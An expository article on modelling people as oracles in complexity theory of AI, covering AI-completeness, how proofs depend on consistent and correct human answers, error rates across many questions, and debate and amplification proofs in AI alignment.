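# Noisy, inconsistent and manipulable human oracles in complexity models of AI

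## What a human oracle is and what it is used to prove

A human oracle is a person or group of people that a mathematician models as something an algorithm can question in a single step. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For decades, people could easily do some tasks that nobody could program a computer to do, such as reading distorted text or saying what is odd about a photograph. If an algorithm can hand such tasks to a person, researchers can ask how hard the rest of a problem is, and which other tasks a machine could do if it matched the person.

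Working systems were sending strings to people and getting strings back before there was a theory of human oracles. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2012) lists several. Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays people small sums for tasks thought to be beyond current programs. Some search programs ask a person to score each candidate for beauty, because nobody can write a formula for it. Spammers forward the "prove you are human" puzzles on websites to low-paid workers.

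Proofs about such systems usually assume that the returned string is correct and would be the same if the program asked again. But people make mistakes, share misconceptions and contradict themselves, and their answers change with the wording of the question or with the person who asks it. Whether a proof still holds with such answers depends on where it relies on the oracle, so this section first describes the parts of such a proof.

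### Reductions, oracles and complete problems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes three problems: whether two numbers share a factor greater than 1, whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true, and whether White has a winning strategy from a given position on an n-by-n chessboard. A computer can solve all three in principle, but they seem to differ greatly in practical difficulty. Complexity theorists measure that difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. They call a method efficient, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

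Many problems appear to be easier to check than to solve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to solve but only a glance to check. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a machine can check efficiently. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether every problem in NP can also be solved efficiently.

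A reduction is a method for solving one problem efficiently by using a solver for another. The standard teaching example, which the course notes *np-hardness* also use, is CLIQUE. This is the problem of deciding whether a network of points, some joined by lines, contains k points that are all joined to each other, for a given number k. The proof that CLIQUE is "NP-complete" has two parts.

The first half is a membership proof, which shows that CLIQUE is in the class NP. If someone names k points, a machine can check that a line joins every pair of them. For 20 points, that means checking 190 pairs.

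The second half, the hardness proof, shows that every problem in the class reduces to CLIQUE. It is enough to reduce one problem already known to be hard, usually 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives such as "x, or not y, or z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. The reduction turns a formula with m clauses into a network with one point for each alternative in each clause, 3m points in all. It joins two points if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" would. If the network has m points that are all joined to each other, they correspond to one alternative from every clause, with no contradictions, so making those alternatives true satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one alternative true in every clause, and choosing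 the point for one true alternative from each clause gives the m points. A fast method for CLIQUE would therefore give a fast method for 3SAT. In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability problems of this sort, so a fast method for CLIQUE would give one for every problem in NP.

A complete problem is one with both properties: it belongs to the class, and every problem in the class reduces to it.

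The reduction from 3SAT asks the CLIQUE solver one question and returns its answer. Other reductions, called Turing reductions, can ask many questions and use the earlier answers to choose the later ones. To study these, complexity theorists replace the solver with an oracle, a hypothetical box that correctly answers any question of one kind in one step. This shows how much work would remain if that kind of question were so easy to answer. Wikipedia's *Oracle machine* gives the example of the class written P with a superscript SAT, which contains every problem a machine can solve in polynomial time if it can consult an oracle for satisfiability. When the oracle is a person, each further question is another chance of a wrong answer. Suppose a Turing reduction asks people 100 yes-or-no questions, and they answer each one correctly three times in four. The ordinary theory guarantees the reduction's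 output only when all 100 answers are correct.

### "AI-complete" as an informal label

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s, by analogy with "NP-complete". Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral dissertation on daydreaming already used the term in the sense of a reduction, meaning that a solution to any one problem in artificial intelligence could be used to solve the rest. The term reached the wider computing world through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, which applies it to any problem whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence and adds that such a problem is "just too hard". Its examples are building a system with human-level vision and building one with human-level natural language ability. The 1991 edition said that all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context these tasks need, and the 2003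 edition repeats the sentence with the year changed. Machine translation regularly appears on lists of AI-complete problems, but language models have since made it routine.

In 2007, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the notion of AI-completeness worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, suggested one candidate, deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. He conceded that no algorithm decides this in every case, which makes it an odd candidate for something people can do. Another message in the same thread, also titled *AI-completeness*, conjectured that no strategy game that people can follow and play is AI-complete. It noted that this looks strange in ordinary complexity theory, where chess and go (on boards of growing size) ostensibly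 belong to a higher class than the search for proofs of limited length. If the conjecture is right, "AI-complete" does not mark a point on the usual scale of difficulty, and someone has to define a separate class for it.

### Hard for programs, possible for some people

The earliest formal attempt that Yampolskiy reviews came from computer security. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) wanted a test that most people pass and current programs fail, such as reading a distorted word before opening an email account. They needed to assume that some problem is hard, just as encryption relies on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

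They defined an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of problem instances, for example images of distorted words. D is a probability distribution over S, which fixes how often each image comes up. The function f gives the right answer to each. The definition then brings in people: for some fraction α of humans, larger than zero, a human H must satisfy

Pr[H(x) = f(x)] > δ, with x drawn from D,

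where δ is the accuracy required. If δ is 0.7, a person who reads three images in four correctly will do. The fraction α can be tiny. There is no limit on time either, and von Ahn and colleagues are content to assume people who live for hundreds of years if the problem takes that long.

A problem counts as hard, for accuracy δ and running time τ, if no current program reaches that accuracy within that time and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. Von Ahn and colleagues relied on consensus, rather than a proof like the one for CLIQUE, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes a CAPTCHA, so nobody can prove that no program passes. They required a reduction instead. A test is a CAPTCHA only if there is a program A that solves the hard problem when it is given, as a subroutine, any program B that passes the test often enough.

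The definition treats the right answer f as separate from people's answers, so people can be wrong. The probability is taken over the random choice of image. Von Ahn and colleagues let the solving program use random coins, but they write the human as a function H(x) with no randomness. A person who misreads the same quarter of the images every time gets the same score as one who errs at random a quarter of the time, although asking again would help only with the random errors.

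### Counting human work and machine work

Von Ahn and colleagues used people to say which problems count. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) instead makes a person part of the model of computation. It defines a human-assisted Turing machine, which is a Turing machine (the simple abstract computer on which complexity theory rests) that can consult a human. The theory measures the human's work and the machine's work separately, because an algorithm may save human effort by using more computing, and a single total would hide that trade-off.

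Their treatment of the Turing test shows why the two counts are useful. In that test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. A program could hold a conversation of n sentences by passing the judge's words to a human oracle. If the oracle remembers the conversation, the program forwards only each new sentence, and both counts grow in proportion to n. If the oracle forgets everything between questions, the program has to send the whole conversation each time, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + n sentences. For a conversation of 100 sentences, that is 5,050 instead of 100. The human count stays at 100 if every answer counts as one step. If reading time is counted in proportion to length, the human count also grows with the square of n.

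The result depends on how the human is modelled, and Shahaf and Amir gave more than one model. Yampolskiy describes four. Each model represents the human by a set of languages, where a language is the set of strings for which the right answer is "yes".

- **Constant time.** The human decides whether a string x belongs to a language L in a fixed time, however long x is. The 100 questions of the example cost 100 steps, and every answer is right.
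- **Timed answers.** Each language L comes with a function f, and the human needs f(|x|) steps for a string of length |x|. If a question has 50 words and each word takes one step to read, reading alone brings the bill to 5,000 steps.
- **Answers right with probability p.** Each language comes with a number p between 0 and 1, the chance that the human answers correctly. With p at three quarters, 25 of the 100 answers are wrong on average.
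- **Answers that depend on reward.** Each language comes with a utility function u, because people do better on tasks that pay.

The theory therefore included a probabilistic human from the start. Anyone who assumes a perfect human has chosen the simplest of the four models and should explain why it fits.

The third model still leaves out much about how people make mistakes. It assigns a single p to the whole language, so an easy question and a tricky one of the same kind have the same chance of a correct answer. Yampolskiy's definition also leaves open whether an error on one question makes an error on the next more likely, and whether repeating a question produces a new draw or the old answer. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) includes both kinds of repeated answer in its model, as "fresh" and "cached" responses.

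### Yampolskiy's three classes and two oracles

Yampolskiy's 2012 paper borrows the vocabulary of NP-completeness almost word for word. An AI problem is one that a human oracle can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm converts every other AI problem into it. These conditions match the two halves of the CLIQUE proof, except that a problem now belongs to the class because people can solve it, rather than because proposed evidence can be checked quickly. Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test meets both conditions, then reduces it to other problems.

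A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem has a polynomial-time Turing reduction to it, whether or not people can solve it. Yampolskiy's example is programming, defined as turning any description in ordinary language into working code. A box that could do this would pass the Turing test, since one could ask it for a program that replies as an average person would. But writing such a program is itself a programming task, and in 2012 nobody knew whether people could do it. Programming was therefore shown to be AI-hard, but it was not proved to be AI-complete.

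A problem is AI-easy if an ordinary machine can solve it in polynomial time with an oracle for some AI problem. "Easy" here means no harder than what people can do, apart from some added computation. Ranking 1,000 photographs by beauty is AI-easy if people can say which of two photographs is more beautiful, because a standard sorting method needs only about 10,000 such comparisons.

The definitions differ slightly in the kind of reduction they use. AI-complete is defined in terms of converting one problem into another, which suggests a single question to the oracle. The definition of AI-hard and the argument about the Turing test use Turing reductions, which allow many questions. The difference matters little if the oracle is perfect, but if it is right only three times in four, a reduction that asks a hundred questions runs a hundred risks of error instead of one.

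All three classes depend on which human the oracle stands for, and Yampolskiy offers two options. HumanBest is the union of all minds, so it can work out anything that any person can. HumanAverage returns the average decision of human minds on the question as the number of minds goes to infinity. Either may use a computer only to change the format of a question, such as by playing a string of bits as a video, because otherwise the class would measure people and computers together.

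The two oracles can disagree. If everyone alive were asked whether White can force a win from a difficult chess position, a few grandmasters would see the answer, so HumanBest would give it. Most people would guess, and HumanAverage would give their answer, which may be wrong. HumanBest seems safer to use in a proof, but its definition gives no way to find the person who is right, which anyone building the oracle from real people would need. HumanAverage is closer to something one could build, by polling, but "average" has a clear meaning only for numbers and, with a majority rule, for yes-or-no answers. It has hardly any for a paragraph of text. Yampolskiy allows a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate instead, but doesn't specify which one.

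Work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, uses the same form of argument. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sorts training methods by the problems they could solve with a human judge who is reliable within fixed limits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) models human judgement as an oracle and argues that the oracle must be stochastic to fit most real situations. The idea of completeness can also be carried over. A limited goal for an AI system, such as obeying instructions, could be called "alignment-complete" if achieving it would make it possible to get the system to pursue everything people value. In a reduction showing this, the human oracle would be answering questions that the AI system may have written.

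## Where the proofs rely on fixed and correct answers

A proof about a human oracle usually treats the person as a mathematical function O, which takes a question q and returns an answer O(q). The notation is convenient, but it makes assumptions about people before the argument has begun. A proof written this way may rely on any of four properties:

- *Repeatability*: the same question always gets the same answer.
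- *Correctness*: the answer is right by a standard that does not depend on the oracle.
- *No memory*: earlier questions make no difference to the answer.
- *Neutral wording*: the phrasing of the question and the identity of the asker make no difference either.

Writing an oracle's answer as O(q) makes it depend only on the question q, because a function has one value for each input. The same question therefore always gets the same answer, regardless of who asks it or what was asked before. But answers can still vary with phrasing. "Is this contract valid?" and "Would this contract hold up in court?" are different strings, so O can return "yes" to one and "no" to the other and still be a function. The notation doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Authors have to assume correctness and consistency across phrasings separately, and these assumptions are easy to miss when they take the form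 of a remark like "encode the problem as a question".

An oracle can have some of these properties without the others. In Wang's model, the oracle draws each answer from a distribution that may depend on earlier questions and answers, then caches it and returns the same answer if the question is repeated. The oracle is therefore repeatable but still has a memory. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) use an oracle that has no memory and isn't repeatable. It answers every call independently, even when the question is a repeat. They also observe that the framing of true evidence can shape how people interpret it, so neutral wording can fail even if nobody lies.

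A reader can find what a proof requires of the oracle by checking each line that uses an answer. The proof requires repeatability if it uses the same question twice or refers to "the" answer. It requires correctness if it infers the true solution of a problem from an answer. If it uses several questions in a row but treats each one separately, it requires an oracle without memory. If it replaces one string with another that has the same meaning, it requires answers that don't depend on wording. The last step is to count the questions and examine how the output depends on the answers.

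A proof may also borrow a theorem that fails when an oracle is added. One example is IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to the theorem, a checker with little time can verify the answer to any such problem by questioning one all-powerful but untrustworthy prover. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that this is false in general once the computation can consult a black box, so a proof that models people as an oracle can't simply cite the theorem.

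### The Turing test as an AI problem

To prove that the Turing test is AI-complete, Yampolskiy first argues that it belongs to the class of problems a human oracle can solve. The test measures whether a contestant performs like a human, and human oracles perform at human level by definition.

Whether this works depends on what "solve" means. If the standard is the oracle's own answer, the oracle meets it automatically, and the claim amounts to little more than that people answer as people do. Even this requires people to give the same answer each time. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question afresh each time and is right three times in four. Two of their answers agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Such a person would fail to match their own earlier answer more than a third of the time.

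If the standard is instead the judge's verdict, success is no longer automatic, because judges can mistake a person for a machine. The proof now contains a second human oracle, the judge, whom Yampolskiy does not model, and it needs a pass mark. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the pass mark in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, after the chatbot's promoters announced that it had passed by fooling 33% of judges. He noted that Turing predicted programs would fool people 30% of the time by 2000, but never made that figure the condition for passing.

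The remaining option is an independent answer key, like the function f in von Ahn and colleagues' definition of a CAPTCHA. Someone then has to show empirically that people's answers match the key, because no definition can establish that they do.

Recent proofs about debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, mostly treat human judgement as correct by definition, and do so openly. *Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses the example of drafting a legal contract, where "correctness is defined by human judgement". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls human judgement the "ground-truth oracle". *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) breaks a claim into a tree of smaller claims and defines the truth of the smallest ones as whatever the oracle answers.

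These theorems are sound, but they establish only that a debate reaches the verdict people would reach if they judged every one of the smallest claims. That may be enough for a question about what a contract means, since in a dispute the contract means roughly what a court takes it to mean. It is not enough for a question in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, where the debaters end up arguing about which version of a library is running in production, because the version doesn't depend on what the judge thinks. For questions of that kind, a proof needs the human answers to be correct. For questions like the contract, repeatability and neutral wording matter even more, because only people's answers determine which answer is right.

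### HumanBest is not one function

Membership has another problem if the oracle is HumanBest, the union of all human minds. Suppose Ana answers "yes" to a question and Ben answers "no". The union contains both answers, but a function has to return one. If people disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose the answers, or about 10³⁰. Whichever way is chosen, on each question the resulting function agrees with some human, and nothing in the definition determines which function is the oracle.

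The obvious repair, taking the answer of whoever is right, brings in an independent standard and makes the class far too large. For any yes-or-no question, somebody would say "yes" and somebody else "no", so one of them is right. The repaired oracle would therefore decide whether any given computer program eventually halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

A better repair requires one person to get every instance of a problem right. Shahaf and Amir's models, in which a human decides whole languages, already have this form. But this makes HumanBest a collection of functions, so a program that consults it must also specify the problem or the person who should answer. No step in Yampolskiy's proof supplies this information. HumanAverage avoids this difficulty on yes-or-no questions, except when votes are tied, but majority answers to related questions can still contradict each other.

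### Turning any problem into a conversation

To prove hardness, Yampolskiy has to show that every AI problem converts into the Turing test. He argues that any problem people can solve has an input string that encodes the problem and an output string that encodes the solution. He uses the input as a question in the test and the output as the expected answer. This conversion takes polynomial time.

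Giving each input a single output string assumes that the human's answers are repeatable, and treating that string as an encoding of the solution assumes that they are correct. Using the input as a question in a conversation assumes that the answer doesn't depend on how the question is worded or who asks it, since both have changed. A chess position that a client once sent to a paid analyst now comes from an interrogator who wants to know whether the other party is a machine. A contestant who wants to seem human has a reason to hesitate and give a wrong answer when asked to multiply two ten-digit numbers. Yampolskiy also mentions a "complete" test with one question from every problem that people can solve, which further assumes that the contestant has no memory, since earlier questions could affect later answers.

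The largest gap is that a program can pass the Turing test without always answering correctly. In the reduction from 3SAT to CLIQUE, a correct answer about the network is a correct answer about the formula. But a program that passes the Turing test only has to give answers that a person might plausibly give. If people get a question right three times in four, a perfect imitator gets it wrong one time in four and still passes. The reduction to the Turing test therefore solves the original problem only if human answers are always correct.

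The mismatch is worst for HumanBest, because a problem that only a few grandmasters can solve counts as an AI problem, but a program can pass for human while playing chess badly. The proof would hold if the contestant had to be indistinguishable from an infallible HumanBest, but ordinary people would fail that test.

### Question answering, speech and programming

Yampolskiy next reduces the Turing test to question answering. A program turns each of the judge's statements into a question for a question-answering oracle and sends back the answer as its reply. The questions must be able to contain information from previous ones. Otherwise, he notes, machines of the time could already answer them, such as IBM's Watson, which had performed remarkably well on the quiz show Jeopardy! against human champions.

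The condition is a sensible way to handle memory. The program copies the conversation so far into each question, so the oracle doesn't have to remember anything. It also shouldn't, because someone who has already read nineteen versions of the same growing conversation may well answer the twentieth differently from someone who has read none of them.

The reduction from question answering to speech understanding takes a single step, in which text-to-speech software reads the written question aloud to an oracle for speech understanding. The words stay the same, so the step assumes little more than that hearing a question instead of reading it doesn't change the answer. But a listener can't hear the difference between "principal" and "principle", or the brackets in a formula, and can't look back at the first line of a 200-word question. Yampolskiy describes the software as fast and accurate,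 but accurate pronunciation does not guarantee that people will answer a spoken question as they would a written one. "Understanding" must also include answering, since an oracle that only transcribed speech would return the question.

Yampolskiy again relies on the definition of the oracle for the membership of both problems, so the doubts about the word "solved" apply here too.

Yampolskiy's claim that programming is AI-hard uses a hypothetical code-writing solver as the oracle instead of a person, so human error does not affect it. The reduction requests a separate program for each statement in a Turing test. An average human could answer the same statement in many ways, and the solver may choose any of them. Any choice works for a single reply, but programs written for different statements could contradict each other, with one describing a childhood in Lima and the next a childhood in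 Leeds. He writes that a full transcript "may" accompany each request, for disambiguation, but the proof requires one.

With the transcript included and a fixed standard for passing, this reduction is stronger than the other two because it never treats a human answer as the correct solution. But it proves programming AI-hard only if the Turing test is AI-complete, so every gap in the earlier proof that it is AI-complete also weakens this claim.

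### One hundred questions

Even small error rates can matter when a reduction asks many questions. The earlier reduction, which asks people 100 yes-or-no questions, might give the right output only if every answer is right. If each answer is right with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each answer is right | Wrong answers on average | Chance that all 100 are right |
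|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | about 3 in 10 trillion |
| 99% | 1 | about 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | about 99% |

Holland and colleagues follow the usual convention for randomised machines, that a machine decides a problem if its output is right with probability above two thirds. For the machine to meet that standard here, people could make no more than about four mistakes in every thousand answers.

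These figures assume that mistakes are independent. If all mistakes had one shared cause, so that people got either all 100 questions right or all 100 wrong, the 75% oracle would answer every question correctly 75% of the time. Without any assumption about how mistakes are related, we can guarantee only that the chance of at least one mistake is no more than 100 times the chance of a mistake on a single question. At an error rate of 1%, that limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

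Some reductions can tolerate wrong answers. Li and colleagues compare two ways of combining answers. Under AND, a claim holds only if every supporting claim holds, so when all of them are true, a single wrong answer flips the result. Under majority, a claim holds if most of its supporting claims do. They measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, which is defined using an adversary who flips a random set of answers that always changes the result. The adversary tries to keep every answer's chance of being flipped as low as possible. If the lowest limit that all those chances can meet is 1/ρ, the sensitivity is ρ.

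For an AND of n true claims, the adversary can change the result by flipping one claim at random. Each claim then has a 1/n chance of being flipped, so the sensitivity is n. For a majority in which two thirds of the answers are "yes", the adversary has to flip a sixth of all the answers, which is a quarter of the yeses. If it chooses them at random, each yes has a 1/4 chance of being flipped, so the sensitivity is 4 however many answers there are.

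With 100 questions answered at 75% accuracy, the reliability of the output depends heavily on how the reduction combines the answers. If it takes the AND and every true answer is "yes", the output is right about 3 times in 10 trillion. If it takes the majority across the 100 different questions and 67 of the true answers are "yes", people give 58.5 yeses on average and the output is right about 97% of the time. If only 51 of the true answers are "yes", the majority is right about half the time.

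*Doubly-Efficient Debate* handles the same problem for stochastic answers with a number K. If two oracles' chances of answering "yes" never differ by more than δ on any question, the machine's chance of outputting "yes" must differ by less than K times δ between them. For the AND of 100 true claims, going from perfect answers to 99% accuracy cuts the chance of the right output from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 63. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability instead, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly affect the truth of the main one. They argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Their protocol rejects such arguments even when they are true, which seems an acceptable limitation.

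Another approach is to rely on fewer judgements. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem a debate can decide, the judge needs to look up only about log n items in the transcript, where n is the length of the input. Suppose this is 20 items for an input of a million symbols. A judge who handles each item correctly 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting all 20 right. If the judge is right only 75% of the time, the chance is about 0.3%.

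Repeatability can matter even when each debate uses only one human answer. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a system called Alice splits a claim into smaller claims, and a second system, Bob, picks one at random to pursue. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim. If Alice's original answer was wrong, she loses with probability at least 1 in ρᵈ, where ρ is the sensitivity. For a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so the debate has to run many times for Bob to be confident of catching her.

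In the proof, an honest Alice wins every run because the oracle agrees with her at the end. If the judge instead answers independently in each run and is right three times in four, Alice wins all 64 runs with probability 0.75⁶⁴, or about 1 in 100 million. The theorem assumes a fixed oracle, so this does not contradict it, but applying it to real judges would require a different rule for combining the runs.

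### Chains of reductions

Complexity theorists can chain polynomial-time reductions because if A reduces to B and B reduces to C, then A reduces to C, still in polynomial time. Yampolskiy chains reductions from the Turing test to question answering, and from there to speech understanding.

When reductions are chained, the number of questions for human oracles can multiply at each step. If one reduction requires answers to 100 questions, and answering each requires another reduction with 100 questions for people, they must answer 10,000 questions. At 99% accuracy, the chance that all their answers are correct is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. For a 99% chance that all are correct, people could make only about one mistake per million answers.

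Yampolskiy's chain rewords the questions twice without increasing their number, first from conversation into stand-alone questions and then from writing into speech. Suppose each rewording independently changes one answer in twenty. After both, nearly 10% of the answers have changed at least once, even if people never make an ordinary mistake.

The same question may also arise in separate parts of a chain that have no record of each other. If each answer is drawn independently and is correct 75% of the time, two answers to that question conflict 37.5% of the time, and the algorithm then continues from a contradiction.

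Later questions can depend on earlier answers, too. Placing a new photograph in a beauty ranking of 100 takes seven comparisons, each of which halves the range of possible positions. If the first answer is wrong, the search continues in the wrong half, and six correct answers afterwards cannot fix the mistake. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer can correct some of these errors, if people judge afresh each time and are right more often than not.

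### The model as an analogy

A natural defence of these proofs is that their model of the human was never meant literally. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, with the stated aim of gaining intuition. The resulting system can solve problems in P if H answers questions directly, problems in NP if H checks an argument found by an AI system, and all problems in PSPACE if H judges a debate between two AI systems that take turns for a polynomial number of rounds and play perfectly. The paper adds that these arguments "are analogies only" and that practical machine learning is not expected to reach all of PSPACE.

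In the comments on Evan Hubinger's post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, readers argued over the two interpretations. Hubinger assumes a human who can "reliably solve any problem in P" but nothing beyond it. One of his proofs concerns amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. The person reads a description of a simple computer's current state, carries out one step and passes the new state to the model, which does the same, until the computer halts. Taken literally, this demands great accuracy from the person, because a computer with 30 bits of memory can run for more than a billion steps, and someone who gets one step in a million wrong would make about a thousand errors.

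One commenter argued that existing safety arguments do not cover the systems people will actually build, because those arguments describe only the optimum of training, which real training will never reach. The commenter reasoned that these training methods would solve problems outside P at the optimum, and that nobody can build a machine that does so in practice. One reply was that P stands for whatever the human judge can solve. On that reading, the commenter's premise becomes that nobody can build a machine that solves problems the judge can't, which is much less plausible.

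Another comment in the thread explained that P is a poor literal description of what people can do, because P is defined by how running time grows with input size, while people have a limited amount of time. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete. But a person can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

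Hubinger answered that he had assumed what he needed for the proofs, and that it was reasonable to read them as something like analogies for comparing the proposals' theoretical power. He agreed that arguments about the optimum do not necessarily apply to real models, and said that one would then need guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

The proofs can still be used to compare designs under the same idealised conditions, since a design that fails with a perfect judge is unlikely to work with a worse one. They can also show how a method is supposed to work, though a commenter pointed out that the debate proof does this better than the amplification proof. The debate proof works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also the reason to expect debate to reward honesty in practice. The amplification proof relies on simulating a computer step by step, which is not how anyone expects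 amplification to work, so it is less informative about the real method.

An analogy cannot show that people have any of the four properties, or how often they can err before the method fails. It cannot support a claim of completeness either, because completeness requires every reduction to hold literally. Someone who treats the human oracle as only an analogy can still argue that progress on the Turing test would probably help with speech understanding, but cannot claim that this has been proved.

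The theorem concerns a judge H whose answers define the problem, and it gives no guarantee for a judge who departs from H only rarely. Irving and colleagues go a little further than this allows when they write that the PSPACE argument indicates some threshold of judging ability, beyond which only the capacity of the AI systems limits debate in practice. When H checks a single argument, for example, H must reject every argument for a false claim. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arguments of 100 bits, so a judge who wrongly accepted one in a million would accept more than 10²⁴ of them, and a strong enough system would need to find only one.

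Elsewhere, "AI safety via debate" treats the quality of human judges as an empirical question. Its first experiment used an image classifier as the judge, so that mistakes could be counted. The classifier had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. Debate can therefore help a judge that makes mistakes, but a classifier of this kind, unlike a person, always gives the same answer for the same pixels.

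## Random error and when asking again repairs it

A person who gets each question right three times in four does not compute a function, so "people decide this problem" needs a new meaning. Complexity theorists take one from randomised machines. A stochastic oracle, whose answer to each question is a random draw from a probability distribution, decides a problem if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever the right answer is "yes", it answers "yes" with probability at least 2/3.
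- Whenever the right answer is "no", it answers "yes" with probability at most 1/3.

People in the running example meet both, because they say "yes" with probability 75% in the first case and 25% in the second.

The definition leaves out questions to which people say "yes" between 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, for example 55% of the time. Theorists call such a restriction a promise. The guarantee doesn't cover these questions, so the oracle may answer them either way.

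Under the promise, a proof that a problem belongs to the class must also show that at least two thirds of answers are right on every case. Yampolskiy's appeal to the definition of a human oracle can't show this. Average accuracy can't either, since people who are right on 75% of CAPTCHA images might always misread the same quarter of them.

The promise also changes which problem people are said to solve. Suppose lawyers split 55 to 45 on whether a clause is enforceable. HumanAverage, which returns the majority view, answers "yes". Under the promise the clause has no defined answer, so the membership claim holds only for the problem with such clauses removed. That may be a large loss, since people often go to court over clauses on which lawyers disagree. The reduction in a hardness proof must also avoid contested questions, because if it turns a clear case of the original problem into one,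 the oracle's answer does not reliably decide that case.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* instead applies the thresholds to the final output of the whole computation, which must be "yes" with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3. People can be evenly split on any question along the way. This is more realistic, but checking the computation then takes far more work.

### Taking the majority of many answers

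Amplification means asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer. Suppose n people answer independently and each is right with probability p, where p is above one half. The majority can be wrong only if the share of right answers falls to one half or below, which is at least p − 1/2 short of its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent draws falls short by t or more:

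Pr[average ≤ p − t] ≤ exp(−2nt²).

If p is three quarters, t is 1/4 and the bound becomes exp(−n/8), which is about 0.000085 for 75 answers. The reduction asks 100 questions, so the chance that any of the majorities is wrong is at most 100 × 0.000085, or 0.85%. Asking each question 75 times requires 7,500 human answers in all, and it raises the reduction's chance of getting every answer right from about 3 in 10 trillion to more than 99%.

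The bound is loose. The exact chance of any wrong majority is about 0.02%, and 49 answers per question would already bring it below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality is still convenient in proofs because it gives a simple formula. Asking each of k questions ln(k/δ) / (2t²) times keeps the total probability of failure below δ.

The number of answers needed per question grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. The chain of reductions with 10,000 questions requires 111 people per question, instead of the 75 required for 100 questions. But the number also grows with the square of 1/t, so questions on which people are barely better than chance require very many answers. The table shows the number of answers per question that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 100 questions and a total failure rate below 1%, rounded up to an odd number to avoid ties.

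| Chance that each answer is right | Answers per question | Answers in all |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 75% | 75 | 7,500 |
| 2/3 | 167 | 16,700 |
| 60% | 461 | 46,100 |
| 55% | 1,843 | 184,300 |
| 51% | 46,053 | 4,605,300 |

The 2/3 in the promise is therefore a convention. Any fixed threshold above one half would define the same class of problems, though the number of times the question must be asked would change. At exactly one half, asking again doesn't help, and below it the majority is less reliable than a single answer. If people are right 45% of the time, the majority of 75 answers is right only about 19% of the time.

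The calculation assumes that the 75 answers to any one question are independent, which isn't true when people share a misconception. Mistakes on different questions can be related in any way, because adding up the 100 failure chances doesn't require independence.

When a reduction chooses later questions based on earlier answers, the proof needs one more step. The run in which every answer is right contains 100 particular questions. If the majority is right on each of them, the actual run is identical to this one. So it is enough to add up the failure probabilities of those 100 questions, and only they have to satisfy the promise. If one of them falls in the gap, the proof must show that the reduction reaches the right output whichever answer comes back.

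Amplification also works for the judge in *Debate is efficient with your time*. At 75% accuracy per item, the judge had about a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 items right. If 61 people look up each item, giving 1,220 answers in total, that chance rises above 99%.

### Fresh and cached answers

All of this assumes that each repetition draws a new, independent answer. Wang calculates what happens when answers are cached, so that asking again only repeats the first draw. Wang mainly has language models in mind, but the mathematics is the same for people.

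In Wang's simplest case, a hidden fact is true or false with equal probability and only one question bears on it. Let d be the total variation distance between the answers people give when the fact is true and when it is false. To find d, take the difference between the two probabilities for each possible answer, add up these differences and halve the sum. With a cached answer, no method of using the oracle can identify the fact with probability greater than

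(1 + d) / 2.

In the running example, people say "yes" 75% of the time if the fact is true and 25% of the time if it is false. The two probabilities of "yes" differ by 0.5, as do the two probabilities of "no", so d is 0.5 and the ceiling is 75%. The best strategy is to believe the answer. Asking again produces the same answer, so it adds no information.

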